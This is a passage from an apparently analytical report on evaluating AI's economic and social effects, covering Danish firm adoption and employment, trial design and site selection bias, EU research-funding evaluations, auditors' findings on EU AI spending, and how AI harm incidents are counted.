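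*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), a working paper that Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, published in September, links those answers to a monthly register of every wage payment in the country. The three economists who gave the talk at the Bank of England wrote it. Adopters were larger and employed more people in jobs exposed to AI, so comparing headcounts would have been misleading. Instead, the researchers estimated each firm's trend in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far the firm later departed from it. They then compared adopters with non-adopters in the same narrowly defined industry and month.

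Employment at adopters fell about 6% further below trend than at non-adopters after two years, and about 11% further by late 2025. The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, where employment was about 15% below trend. Large adopters stayed on trend, though they moved some employment out of jobs exposed to AI. The small firms hired less, especially young graduates, but mostly didn't lay people off, and wages didn't change. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment at adopters was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

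Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. A firm's owner may decide on a leaner company and buy AI as part of the same plan, in which case the plan caused some of the change. A small firm may also buy a chatbot because it can't hire a graduate to do the work.

The trend is another reason for care. The gap widens roughly in a straight line, which could reflect either a growing effect or a wrongly estimated trend. Firms were recovering from the pandemic in 2021 and 2022, and if adopters rebounded unusually fast, extending that trend to 2025 would set their expected level too high. Overestimating the trend by one percentage point a year, relative to the other firms, would produce a shortfall of almost three points by late 2025. Explaining all 11 points would take an error of nearly four points a year. That is a large error, and it would have to affect small adopters but not large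 ones, so the trend casts more doubt on the size of the shortfall than on its existence.

Despite the shortfall, total Danish employment shows no clear effect. The simplest reason is that the small firms that adopted early employ few people. If they employed 3% of all workers, a 15% shortfall would be less than half a percent of total employment. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, also suggested that people who would have joined these firms had found jobs elsewhere.

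If she is right, comparing adopters with other firms can overstate the jobs lost to AI. Suppose adopters and comparison firms each employ 100 people, and AI leads the adopters to hire 5 fewer. If the comparison firms hire those 5, the gap between the groups is 10, twice the adopters' real loss, even though total employment hasn't changed. The distortion was probably small in 2023, when only 15% of the surveyed firms used AI and the workers could spread out across the rest, but it grows as more firms adopt AI.

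Employment fell in AI-exposed industries, but Bonin and colleagues traced only about a quarter of the fall to AI adopters shrinking more than their industry peers. The rest arose because these industries contain more firms that were shrinking regardless of AI. A monitoring body that attributed the whole fall to AI would therefore overstate its effect.

Other studies report different results. Chicago Booth's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of a difference-in-differences study of AI chatbots at Danish workplaces, reports no detectable effect on earnings or working hours and rules out effects above 2%. A firm can hire fewer people without changing its existing staff's pay or hours, so the two results are partly compatible. A March 2026 analysis of a firm survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) instead found that AI use was associated with more hiring, a result driven by small firms.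 Growing firms buy new tools and take on staff at the same time, which would push that estimate up. The ECB found the growth among firms using AI for research and innovation, while firms using it to cut labour costs hired fewer people and laid off more.

Repeating the Danish study on newer adopters will be hard. By 2025, 43% of the surveyed firms used AI, and Bonin and colleagues think the remaining non-users are no longer a credible comparison group. The share has since reached 59%, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026). The frequency of the data also matters. When the researchers reran their analysis on the same firms' annual accounts, the effect could have been anywhere from −8% to +5%, so with annual data alone they would not have detected one.

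### Adoption and productivity across Europe

Colajanni's study of European productivity for Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, uses a weaker design on a broader question. It relates AI adoption to output per worker between 2021 and 2025 with a *fixed-effects* regression. This gives each unit in the data its own baseline, so a place that is always rich doesn't count as evidence for AI merely because it also uses a lot of AI. In the example above, fixed effects would remove the constant gap of 8. With two periods and a control for the year, the method is the same as difference-in-differences.

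Fixed effects remove only what stays constant, so they can't exclude anything that changed during those five years at the same time as adoption, such as a wave of investment in new equipment, an influx of skilled workers or the growth of one successful industry. They also can't show whether adoption or the productivity gain came first. A good year leaves firms with money to spend on software, so AI use and productivity could rise together even if the software did nothing. Researchers can test for this by checking whether *next* year's adoption predicts *this* year's productivity, which would mean productivity was rising before the AI arrived.

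The productivity measure is also ambiguous, because output per worker rises both when a firm produces more with the same staff and when it produces the same with fewer. A small Danish firm that stopped hiring and kept its sales steady as staff left would show a real productivity gain, but not the growth most people picture when they read the headline.

Colajanni identifies image recognition and process automation as the technologies with the strongest link to productivity. The strongest of several estimates is probably partly due to luck, like the best of ten clinics in the scheduling example, so another five years of data would probably show weaker links for those two. The paper's abstract also moves from a "relationship" with productivity to an "increase" in it, while the foreword more carefully describes an association. Eurochambres has some interest in the claim of an increase, because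 its members run programmes that help firms adopt AI and the paper recommends more support for adoption.

### How trials acquire selection bias of their own

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but they measure the effect only on those who took part, and the sites that agree to host trials are seldom typical. Economists use the term *site selection bias* when a programme's effects at trial sites differ systematically from its effects elsewhere. The formula for reporting bias also applies here, with "hosted a trial" in place of "reported".

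In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation to clear hardened neck arteries worked relatively well, and its use nearly doubled. But the trials had included only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Death rates at other hospitals later turned out to be significantly higher, and drugs might have been better for some of their patients.

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) describes that case and then measures the bias directly. The American company Opower works with electricity suppliers to send households a letter comparing their consumption with their neighbours'. Leaving some addresses off a mailing list at random is easy, so nearly every supplier ran the scheme as a randomised trial. By February 2013 there were 111 trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used household-level data from the first ten to predict the results of the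 other 101.

The first ten trials cut electricity use by about 1.7%, and the later ones by 1.26%. Allcott tried two standard adjustments for differences between the households, such as whether they had electric heating. The first predicted about 1.7% for the later sites and the second about 1.9%, so neither improved the prediction and the second made it worse. For a national programme, the error would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

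Ordinary business decisions shaped which energy suppliers first sent Opower's energy-saving letters. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers, starting with people they knew, and worked with the first ten that agreed. Suppliers in environmentally minded areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly. Many suppliers began with their heaviest users, who have the most to save, and added lighter users later. Profit-making suppliers mostly waited for proof that the letters worked, and their customers responded less when they did join. An AI vendor's first ten hospitals will probably have the best data systems and the most enthusiastic doctors, for similarly practical reasons. If so, a monitoring body that multiplies their results by the number of hospitals in the country will overestimate the national benefit.

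Allcott also estimated the effect at the first ten sites without using the lotteries, by comparing households before and after the letters or with customers of other suppliers in the same state. Both estimates were far from the trial result. A trial result from elsewhere gave a more accurate estimate for a site than a non-randomised comparison at the site itself.

Choosing the sites at random would remove the bias, but sites can refuse. Evaluators of a large American job-training programme in the 1980s hoped to select them this way, but of the 200 training centres they approached, 16 agreed. A government testing AI in its own offices, however, can instruct them to take part.

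The results of coding tool trials depend heavily on who takes part. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which the average gain was 26%. Junior developers accounted for most of it, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. Two firms could run the same trial well and get quite different averages because one employs more graduates.

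METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks, had a similar problem. It missed keen AI users who refused to take part, and also tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. Developers described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

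Held-back tasks can hide much of an effect. If AI would halve the time on 50 of 100 equally long tasks and cut it by 5% on the rest, the average saving is 27.5%. If developers keep 30 of the first kind out of the study, the average saving on the remaining 70 is about 18%. Random assignment still gives an unbiased estimate for those 70 tasks, but it provides no information about the missing 30.

Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest of those tasks, the finished ones will look quick and AI will look less useful. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and did something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task took. The estimates were also imprecise. AI cut task time by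 an estimated 18% for the original developers, with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new recruits, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more AI helps developers now than it did in the first trial.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which saved about $160,000 if tasks took around two hours each, as in the first trial. METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI hurt the study more than the lower rate did, but the cut probably made it easier for them to decline.

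### Can trials keep up with AI?

The first METR trial ran from February to June 2025, and by early 2026 many developers had already replaced the tools it tested. Surveys and logs are faster, but they can't show what would have happened without AI, so they can't replace trials. Most of the delay in a trial comes before it starts, while researchers recruit people, agree on access to records and collect baseline measurements. A monitoring body that does this preparation once can use it for many trials.

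A standing panel is the most useful investment. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 2 and firms differ with a standard deviation of 20. A one-off trial needs about 1,570 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the body already has each firm's past results, it can compare firms with their own history, which removes most of the variation. In Allcott's data, a model that included each household's earlier electricity use explained 86% of the variation during the trial. If firms' output were that predictable, about 220 firms per group would be enough. Office work is probably less predictable than electricity use, so the number needed would be between the two.

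Short trials also make it easier to keep participants, since more people will put up with a week without AI than with months. METR's first idea for a new design is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay. It is also considering fixed tasks chosen by researchers, which would stop developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most but would make the work less realistic. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That removes the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more people would refuse, and the result would be less precise.

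A monitoring body can get round the refusals by randomly choosing who gets the new version of a tool first and leaving the others on last quarter's, instead of comparing AI with no AI. Few people will refuse to keep using their current tool for another fortnight. This design suits a monitoring body better than it suits METR. It doesn't measure the total effect of AI, but it does show whether the upgrade is worth paying for, which is often the decision a ministry faces. Repeating the comparison at each new release would also give a rough running total of gains since the first trial. Short trials miss effects that take longer to appear, such as staff learning to use the tool well or forgetting how to work without it, so the body should leave some randomly chosen offices on the old version for a year.

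Building a randomised comparison into a planned roll-out is cheaper still. Opower and its partners ran 111 trials in about five years because they chose at random who was sent letters, so the comparison group added no cost. Software licences also usually arrive in batches, and the first batch can be assigned at random. The UK's Department for Business and Trade came close to a proper trial when it gave about 30% of its Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff. It could have drawn a second random group at the same time, given them no licences, and compared the two groups a few months later on a measure it already records for everyone, such as the number of days it takes to answer a letter.

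## What evaluations of EU funding have shown

The European Union funds much of the AI research that a European monitoring body would want to assess, and it has evaluated its funding programmes for decades. Its largest research programme, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of €93.5 billion. The best-known figures about it, the returns per euro spent, come from economic models that assume the grants work. The best evidence on whether grants work comes from a study that compared firms that narrowly won a grant from a much smaller scheme with firms that narrowly missed one.

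### Who checks EU spending

Recipients of EU funding send the European Commission periodic reports on what they have done, and the Commission turns these into indicators. It publishes an interim evaluation partway through a programme and an *ex post* evaluation some years after the programme ends. The Commission's research department, which is responsible for Horizon Europe, also led the programme's interim evaluation, published in April 2025. Outside contractors carried out five supporting studies.

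The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a group inside the Commission that judges the quality of its analysis, reviews some evaluations. Its *RSB Annual Report 2023* reports that it examined eight that year, along with 50 impact assessments (studies the Commission writes before it proposes a law). Regelrådet's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025), an article from Sweden's regulation watchdog, reports that the Board found evaluation quality at an all-time low in 2024. Many evaluations relied too heavily on opinions, often from small samples of people who had chosen to take part, and conclusions frequently didn't match the evidence. The Board's *Mid-term evaluation of the Single Market Programme* (2024) is a negative opinion on one draft evaluation, which the Commission may have improved before publishing it.

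The annexes to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) list a steering group of 29 departments and five executive agencies, but mention no review by the Board. Outside the Commission, the European Court of Auditors checks the EU's accounts and investigates whether particular programmes achieve their aims.

### Money spent, outputs delivered, effects caused

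An evaluator has to find out whether the programme spent its money, whether the funded projects delivered their outputs, and whether the funding caused those outputs. A software company with a €1 million grant may spend it all as agreed and deliver a working hospital tool on time, but the grant didn't cause the tool to be built if the company's investors would have paid for it anyway.

The accounts cover spending fairly well. By the end of 2024 the European Commission had committed €56.6 billion to Horizon Europe's activities and paid out €30.9 billion. But some grant holders pass part of their money on to smaller recipients, and the Commission's systems record these "cascading grants" late or not at all. In the part of the programme that covers digital technology, industry and space, the Commission doesn't know the final recipients of up to €300 million. EU Monitor's *Ex post evaluation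 of Horizon 2020* (2024) notes that Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, signed 90% of its grants on time but had a less positive record on spending errors.

Information on outputs comes mostly from the projects themselves. By January 2025 they had reported 3,703 new products, processes and methods, and 124 validated applications for patents and other intellectual property. The European Commission believes the second number is too low, because some applications are confidential and some projects report late. Participants had also entered at least 700 confidential applications in an online tool, but the Commission couldn't check when they had filed them. Under Horizon 2020, participants had often listed applications that they filed before their project began, so the programme had not produced them.

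The interim evaluation also came too early to observe most results. Of 15,148 signed projects, only 983 (6.5%) had finished by January 2025. That count excludes projects that had been suspended or terminated, which are probably among the least successful. Fewer than a quarter of projects had filed even one periodic report.

Those reports do support a figure of 39,543 full-time jobs "created or maintained". This counts both a researcher hired for the project and a lecturer who would have kept the same job without it, so we can't tell from the total how many jobs the programme created. It will also leave out some projects, because the jobs indicator relies on staff costs in cost reports and the Commission is making more use of *lump-sum grants*, which pay for completed work without requiring those reports. The change typically saves the recipients of a grant €33,200 to €44,200 in staff time.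 That is probably worth the lost data, as long as the Commission asks a random sample of lump-sum projects how many people they employed.

Comparisons with earlier programmes are also risky, because the way costs are measured can change. The Commission estimated that participants in Horizon 2020 spent €135 million to €215 million on administration over the whole programme. Its estimate for the Horizon Europe projects signed so far is €4.75 billion to €6.47 billion, roughly 30 times as much. The Commission attributes the difference mainly to better data and a new survey question. New question wording similarly raised the rate of AI use measured by the US Census Bureau.

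Unlike many funders, the Commission surveys rejected applicants. In mid-2023 its contractors invited 28,843 successful and 82,252 unsuccessful applicants to respond. About 19% of the successful applicants and 13% of the unsuccessful ones did. The Commission compared the replies with the full list of applicants by type of organisation and concluded that no group was underrepresented. That check would detect a shortage of universities or small firms, but not a tendency for satisfied grant holders to reply more often than dissatisfied ones.

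### How one euro became eleven

Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported that each euro spent on Horizon 2020 would yield about €5 in benefits by 2040. The evaluation of the previous programme, which ran from 2007 to 2013, gave a figure of €11. For Horizon Europe, the Commission published both kinds of figure: €5 to €6 in benefits per euro of cost, and up to €11 in extra GDP per euro of grant, each by 2045.

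The first two numbers probably measure different things, as the two figures for Horizon Europe do, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that EU research funding lost more than half its value between programmes.

The €11 comes from NEMESIS, an economic model that a team of external experts ran for the Commission. The calculation works roughly like this:

1. The team enters the grants signed by June 2023, which came to €22.8 billion, or €17.8 billion in 2020 prices.
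2. It treats money for universities and public bodies as basic research (38%) and the rest as applied research (62%).
3. It assumes that each euro of applied research funding leads the recipient to invest another 15 cents, and that EU-funded research performs 15% better than research funded nationally.
4. It assumes that governments pay for the programme by cutting other public investment by the same amount.
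5. The model then uses relationships estimated from past data to project how the research affects productivity, prices, jobs and demand in each country up to 2050.

EU GDP in the model is about 0.085% higher in the early 2030s than without the programme, and the gain then fades. The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran two other models, RHOMOLO and FIDELIO, with about one more year of grants.

| Model | Assumed extra private investment | Assumed advantage over national funding | GDP gain per euro by 2045 |
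|---|---|---|---|
| NEMESIS | 15% | 15% | up to €11 |
| RHOMOLO | 15% | 15% | over €6.50 |
| FIDELIO | 17% | none | €4.40 |

NEMESIS and RHOMOLO use the same main assumptions about the grants but give very different returns, so much of the gap must come from how the models represent the rest of the economy. They also differ on timing. In RHOMOLO the gain peaks in 2024, when few projects had finished, because the model assumes that money affects the economy as soon as a project is signed. The modellers acknowledge that delays are more realistic.

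The Joint Research Centre states that its two models assume recipients use all the money efficiently and that it affects the economy in the expected ways. These assumptions matter more than any gap between the models. If assessors had funded the weakest proposals instead of the strongest, and the money had gone to the same regions and industries in the same years, the models would have estimated the same returns. They can help estimate how large the effects of successful research might be across a continent, but they don't measure whether the funded research succeeded.

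There is a reasonable case for using these model estimates anyway. There is no comparable Europe without Horizon to measure against, and comparing individual firms misses much of the benefit of research, because other firms also gain from the discoveries. Some of the inputs also rest on decent evidence. A more optimistic version of the NEMESIS calculation assumes 35 cents of extra investment per euro. The modellers started from an OECD estimate that each euro of direct government support adds 30 to 66 cents to firms' own research spending, took the bottom of that range and added 5 cents for EU support.

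The optimistic version also relies on a weaker assumption, that EU-funded research performs 20% better than nationally funded research. This is based partly on 2015 data, when 25% of EU-funded research units produced a patent or similar output, against 18% of units without EU funding. But the EU picks strong units, so some of that gap would have existed without the funding. In a better comparison, of papers by the same researchers, those from EU projects appeared in journals with about 21% higher impact. Even this difference may partly reflect researchers saving their best ideas for their EU proposals.

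The European Commission calculated the €5 to €6 by dividing the forecast GDP gains by the programme's cost plus the cost of applying, including for rejected applicants. It estimates that applying has cost €1.9 billion to €2.8 billion so far. Including this cost is good practice, since a scheme that rejects most applicants wastes a lot of their time. However, the Commission used only two forecasts, and FIDELIO's evidently wasn't one of them, because its gain of €4.40 per euro of grant can't produce a ratio of 5.

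ERA Portal Austria's *Commission Communication April 2025* described the results as "up to six euros" in benefits and "up to €11" in GDP gains. Both figures are accurate, but the announcement left out the lower end of the range for GDP gains, which was about €4.

### Firms on either side of the funding line

*The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) took a different approach to studying the SME Instrument, a Horizon 2020 scheme with about €3 billion for small and medium-sized firms. A firm could win between €0.5 million and €2.5 million, usually covering 70% of its costs, to turn an idea into a product ready for sale. Four experts scored each proposal without seeing one another's marks. The agency ranked the proposals in each competition and funded them from the top until the money ran out.

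Because the budget set the cutoff, the last firm to win and the first to lose were often very similar, which allows a regression discontinuity design. The winners' names were public, and the researchers also obtained the confidential list of losers and their ranks for 176 competitions between 2014 and 2017, with 14,904 applications and 719 grants. They matched 74% of the applications to a commercial database of company accounts, patents and investment deals. Before the competitions, winners and losers did not differ systematically in age, assets, revenue or earlier private investment. The assessors would have found it hard to lift a favoured firm above the cutoff, because none of them knew the others' scores or how many grants the budget would cover.

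| Outcome after the competition | Estimated effect of winning |
|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by how often others cite them | 15% to 31% more |
| Chance of applying for any patent | 8 to 15 percentage points higher, against an average of 8% |
| Chance of receiving private equity | 7 to 12 points higher, against an average of 4% |
| Total assets | 48% to 56% higher |
| Employees | 24% to 33% more |
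| Revenue | 28% to 48% higher, but imprecise |

The ranges reflect different ways of fitting the data, including how many applicants on each side of the line to compare. Winning was also estimated to cut the risk of failure by over 100%, which is impossible if taken literally. The statistical model allows probabilities below zero, and only about 6% of all applicants had failed by 2019. The estimate is decent evidence that winners failed less often, but not of how much less.

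Younger and smaller firms gained most, as did firms in industries that depend heavily on outside finance and firms in poorer countries and regions. This pattern suggests that the grants helped mainly by giving money to firms that would have struggled to raise it. The scheme also allowed an unusually good test of another explanation, that a grant helps because it signals quality to investors. Firms that scored at least 12 out of 15 but received no grant because the budget had run out were given a certificate called the Seal of Excellence. Santoleri and colleagues compared these firms with others just below the 12-point line and found that the certificate alone made no difference to performance. The Commission's evaluation of Horizon Europe nevertheless includes a table of how many seals it has awarded. This is a reasonable count of outputs, but a rising total is weak evidence that the firms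 are better off.

As with any regression discontinuity, the estimates apply only to firms near the cutoff. But those are the firms a government needs to know about when deciding whether to enlarge the scheme, because they would be the next to receive funding.

Part of the winners' gain could have come at the expense of rivals. The researchers found no sign that investors had simply moved their money from losing firms to winning firms in the same area. They also found that more firms started up in places and fields where the scheme had awarded grants. However, they had only a few years of data after each competition and could not measure research spending directly.

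The result does not necessarily hold for other schemes. Santoleri and colleagues cite similar studies that found large benefits from a US Department of Energy programme, no effect on investment from a regional programme in Italy, and no effect on survival, patents or venture funding from a programme in China. A monitoring body that wants to know whether a new AI grant works will have to test that grant.

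A second study covers more of Horizon 2020. *The financial firm-level effect of Horizon 2020*, a summary by SwissCore, Switzerland's research liaison office in Brussels, describes an analysis of data on about 40,000 private companies that had applied for funding. The analysis considers only companies with high-quality proposals and adjusts for existing differences between them. It finds that a grant raised employment by around 20%. This is not far below the estimate for the SME Instrument, though the firms, grants and methods all differ.

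These effects on firms can't simply be added up into an effect on the economy, because the extra staff may come from other companies. In NEMESIS, the programme creates research jobs in its early years, but engineers are scarce, so their wages rise and other companies employ fewer of them. A sensible evaluation of the whole programme would use firm-level studies to find out whether the grants change what firms do, and then use the models to estimate the effect on everyone else.

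### What the Commission does well

The study of the SME Instrument was possible because the Commission's agency ranked every applicant, kept the list and let researchers use it. Many funders do not keep usable records of rejected applications. A new AI scheme could keep such records at almost no extra cost if its application form asked permission to link the firm to company registers later.

The Commission is also fairly open about its methods and their weaknesses. Its own evaluation discloses the assumptions behind the €11, the problem with cascading grants and the share of unfinished projects. *Ex post evaluation H2020*, a summary of the Horizon 2020 evaluation, lists surveys of unsuccessful applicants and comparisons with what would have happened without funding among its evidence. The interim evaluation of Horizon Europe reports that 17 of the 272 companies in the EU's fund for innovative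 start-ups had gone bankrupt, as well as the number of supported companies that had reached a value of €100 million.

The Commission also corrects mistakes, though slowly. In December 2025, nearly two years after the original, it issued a corrected version of its *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2025) because several tables contained wrong calculations. On the same day it corrected errors in tables in the interim evaluation of Horizon Europe, including a missing decimal point.

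The European Commission makes less use of experiments than it could. For its 2023–2024 calls, it tried *blind evaluation*, in which assessors don't know who wrote a proposal, in the first stage of 16 of its 17 two-stage calls. Among proposals that passed that stage, the share of participants from countries that usually win little research money fell by 3.3%, compared with 9.4% in ordinary calls. Knowing who the applicants are may bias assessors against those countries, but the ordinary calls may also have covered subjects in which those countries are weaker. The Commission says it didn't set the pilot up as an experiment. The comparison would have been much more informative if it had chosen at random which calls to make blind, although 17 calls are still few. It would have been better to send each proposal to some assessors with the names and to others without them.

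### Regional and recovery money

Cohesion policy, the EU's spending on poorer regions, also has a funding line, because it gives most support to regions whose GDP per head is below 75% of the EU average. Researchers can compare regions on either side of the line, but this comparison is weaker than the one for small firms because there are only about 240 regions in total and few are near the line. Regions just above it also receive cohesion money, though less. The comparison therefore shows the effect of more funding versus less, for everything from roads to AI training, and can't isolate the effect of the AI training.

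The Recovery and Resilience Facility, which the EU created after the pandemic, pays governments when they reach agreed milestones and targets instead of refunding their costs. A milestone might be a new law, and a target might be training 10,000 small firms to use AI. Paying for targets is better than refunding costs, because a government that spends the money but trains no firms isn't paid. But a government that trains 10,000 firms is paid even if none of them benefit, or if all of them would have bought the same training themselves. A government could find out whether the training helped by choosing at random which firms to train first and comparing them with those still waiting.

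### What the auditors found about AI spending

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors published an audit of the EU's support for AI since 2018. The EU had set a target of €20 billion of public and private investment over 2018–2020 and €20 billion a year over the following decade. The auditors found that the Commission had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed, and that nobody had worked out what each country should contribute. As a result, there was no EU-wide overview. The targets also had not changed since 2018, before the arrival of generative AI.

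The Commission generally increased its own spending on AI research, though not always on schedule. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the Commission fell €600 million short of a €2 billion target for 2021–2022 because Horizon Europe started late. Until 2020, the Commission didn't systematically label AI projects, so it had no accurate list of those it funded to use as a sampling frame. Three EU projects to classify types of AI also went ahead without coordination.

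The auditors also looked at what happened after projects ended, which the Commission mostly didn't. One project on cybersecurity for self-driving cars applied with an eight-page plan for using its results and ended with a 117-page plan. The project led to no commercial product, and the Commission had no evidence that anyone had continued the work. A monitoring body that counted completed plans would have recorded it as a success.

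For every €10 million of Horizon 2020 funding, AI projects produced an average of 0.65 patent applications, compared with 0.87 for the programme as a whole. Patent counts may understate what AI projects achieved, because European law makes software hard to patent and many AI researchers publish their code for anyone to use.

The figures also look very low beside those for the SME Instrument, for which Santoleri and colleagues estimate 0.76 extra patents for every *one* million euros of research. Much of the difference must come from who received the money, since Horizon 2020 also funded universities and basic research. Some may come from how patents were counted. Santoleri and colleagues searched patent records, while the Commission relies heavily on project reports, which it acknowledges are incomplete. A monitoring body could avoid relying on such reports by searching the patent register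 for both the organisations it funded and those it turned down.

The Commission agreed to update its investment targets but rejected two of the auditors' other main recommendations. It opposed a wider system for labelling and tracking financial support for AI, saying the system would be expensive and burdensome for governments and recipients. It also rejected performance indicators specific to AI, because its programmes already had indicators and the technology was changing too fast.

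The second objection is fairly persuasive. An indicator written for the AI of 2021 would have missed most of what firms do with it now. But the Commission has labelled AI projects since Horizon Europe began in 2021, so it could publish its existing indicators separately for those projects without asking recipients for anything new. The objection to wider tracking is less convincing. Tracking would cost money, but the target of €20 billion a year does too, and nobody can check whether it is met.

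The European Commission has since tried to fill part of this gap. In May 2026 it published the results of a joint project with the OECD, which assessed each country's AI policies and estimated its public and private AI investment with the method that the AI Observatory will take over. The project examined whether governments and firms are spending the money, but not whether the spending does any good.

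The project also examined how farming, healthcare, manufacturing and transport use AI. For the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, researchers contacted about 250 people and interviewed the 45 who agreed. Many of the organisations that took part sell AI or equipment that uses it, or represent companies that do. No car manufacturer agreed to an interview, so the researchers relied more on workshops for their findings on automated driving. They also chose which uses of AI to study partly by how often these appeared in the literature and how much evidence was available, which favours uses that people chose to write about.

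The OECD acknowledges that its findings may overrepresent the views of better-informed and more active organisations. This is a minor problem for a list of obstacles to using AI, but it would be a serious one if the Commission used the findings to measure progress. The Commission has already used the study as a "baseline" for discussions with each sector, and if a later study had more willing interviewees, AI use could appear to have increased.

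### Digital hubs and the new government projects

European Digital Innovation Hubs are centres, part-funded by the EU, that help small firms and public bodies adopt digital technology, including AI. They measure success partly through a questionnaire on "digital maturity" that clients complete before and after receiving help. This is better than asking for a single opinion at the end, but the score would probably rise without the hub, because a firm that goes to one has already decided to become more digital and most firms are using more AI than they were a year ago. Clients who gave up halfway may also never fill in the second questionnaire.

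A hub with more applicants than it can help could give the same questionnaire to the firms on its waiting list. It could then claim credit only for the difference between the gains of the firms it helped and those of the firms still waiting, as long as it hadn't picked the keenest firms first.

The newest AI funding goes to governments. In the opinion piece *Can the EU's GenAI ambitions survive contact with reality?*, Markeviciute describes three projects to bring generative AI into public administrations. The EU will pay half of their total cost of €36.8 million. One project, led by Italy, is building tools for floods and droughts and ends in June 2030. Eunomia AI, led by Spain with 13 other countries, and EuropAI, led by the Netherlands, both end in June 2029.

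Markeviciute worries that the EU will fund "AI-washing", meaning projects that promise innovation but deliver little, and calls for strict oversight and a larger role for private companies. Companies that have built AI would probably help the projects produce better tools, but they would also have an interest in reporting that the tools worked, so evaluations would still need a comparison group.

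The goals that Markeviciute reports concern delivery. Eunomia AI, for example, aims to put generative AI into 25 public administrations and at least 15 public services. It could meet both targets with a chatbot that staff rarely use. EuropAI plans to build on a Danish platform that already serves more than 28,000 employees, and to offer other countries tools that its partners describe as already piloted and validated. Before adopting one, an administration should ask who validated it and how many tools the partners tried and dropped.

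A proper evaluation would be easiest to arrange for Eunomia AI, since its first pilots are due about a year and a half after the project starts. Each of its 25 administrations could draw lots among 20 of its own teams, so that 250 teams get the tool and 250 don't. Giving the tool to 13 whole administrations and making the other 12 wait would reliably detect only effects of more than one standard deviation, while comparing teams could detect effects about a quarter of that size. The administrations should draw lots among teams in separate offices where possible, so that teams without the tool can't borrow it. Before the pilots, they could record how long each team takes to process an application and how many of its decisions are overturned on appeal.

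## Counting harms

The EU's agency kept a list of every firm that applied for a grant, but nobody keeps a list of everyone whom an AI system has harmed. Monitoring bodies count the harms that somebody reports, and that count depends on how much people use AI, how often it harms them, and how often a harm comes to the body's attention:

$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{reporting probability}$$

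Exposure is the number of times a system is used, and the harm rate is the share of those uses that cause harm. Suppose people ask a medical chatbot 1 million questions in one year and 3 million in the next. The developer improves the chatbot between the two years, and the harm rate falls from 1 answer in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The monitoring body learns of a tenth of the harms in each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
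|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| Harms per question | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | × 0.5 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Share reported | 10% | 10% | × 1 |
| Reports | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |

Each question became half as risky in the second year, but the chatbot harmed 500 more people. Anyone who sees only the last row will therefore conclude that the chatbot is getting more dangerous. Hospitals need to know about the increase, while a patient deciding whether to ask a question needs the harm rate.

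Even if a monitoring body knows that use has tripled, it can't work out the harm rate from its reports. If the chatbot had not improved and victims had become half as likely to report harms, there would have been 3,000 harms but still 150 reports.

In TIME, Booth (2026) cited the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-run catalogue, for a 50% year-over-year rise in reports of AI incidents from 2022 to 2024. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and had hundreds of millions of users two years later, so reports could have risen that fast even if each use became much safer. The year 2022 is also a poor baseline. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project published on the database's blog, attributes the lower number of reports that year to limits in data collection.

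### How the two main lists collect cases

The AI Incident Database grew out of a spreadsheet that its founders started in 2018. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that a research assistant chose keywords for Google searches based on links that two researchers had already gathered, then read the relevant results on the first three pages. It tells users to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all incidents.

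The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,828 by mid-November 2026, up from 721 incidents in August 2024. Anyone can now submit a case through a web form, and editors decide whether to accept it, but a few people do most of the submitting. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most contributors had sent in a single report while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most prolific were current or former editors. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what those few people look for.

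The OECD's monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it works like this:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
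3. The models repeat the sorting on each article, and the most common label among the articles wins.
4. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any duplicates.

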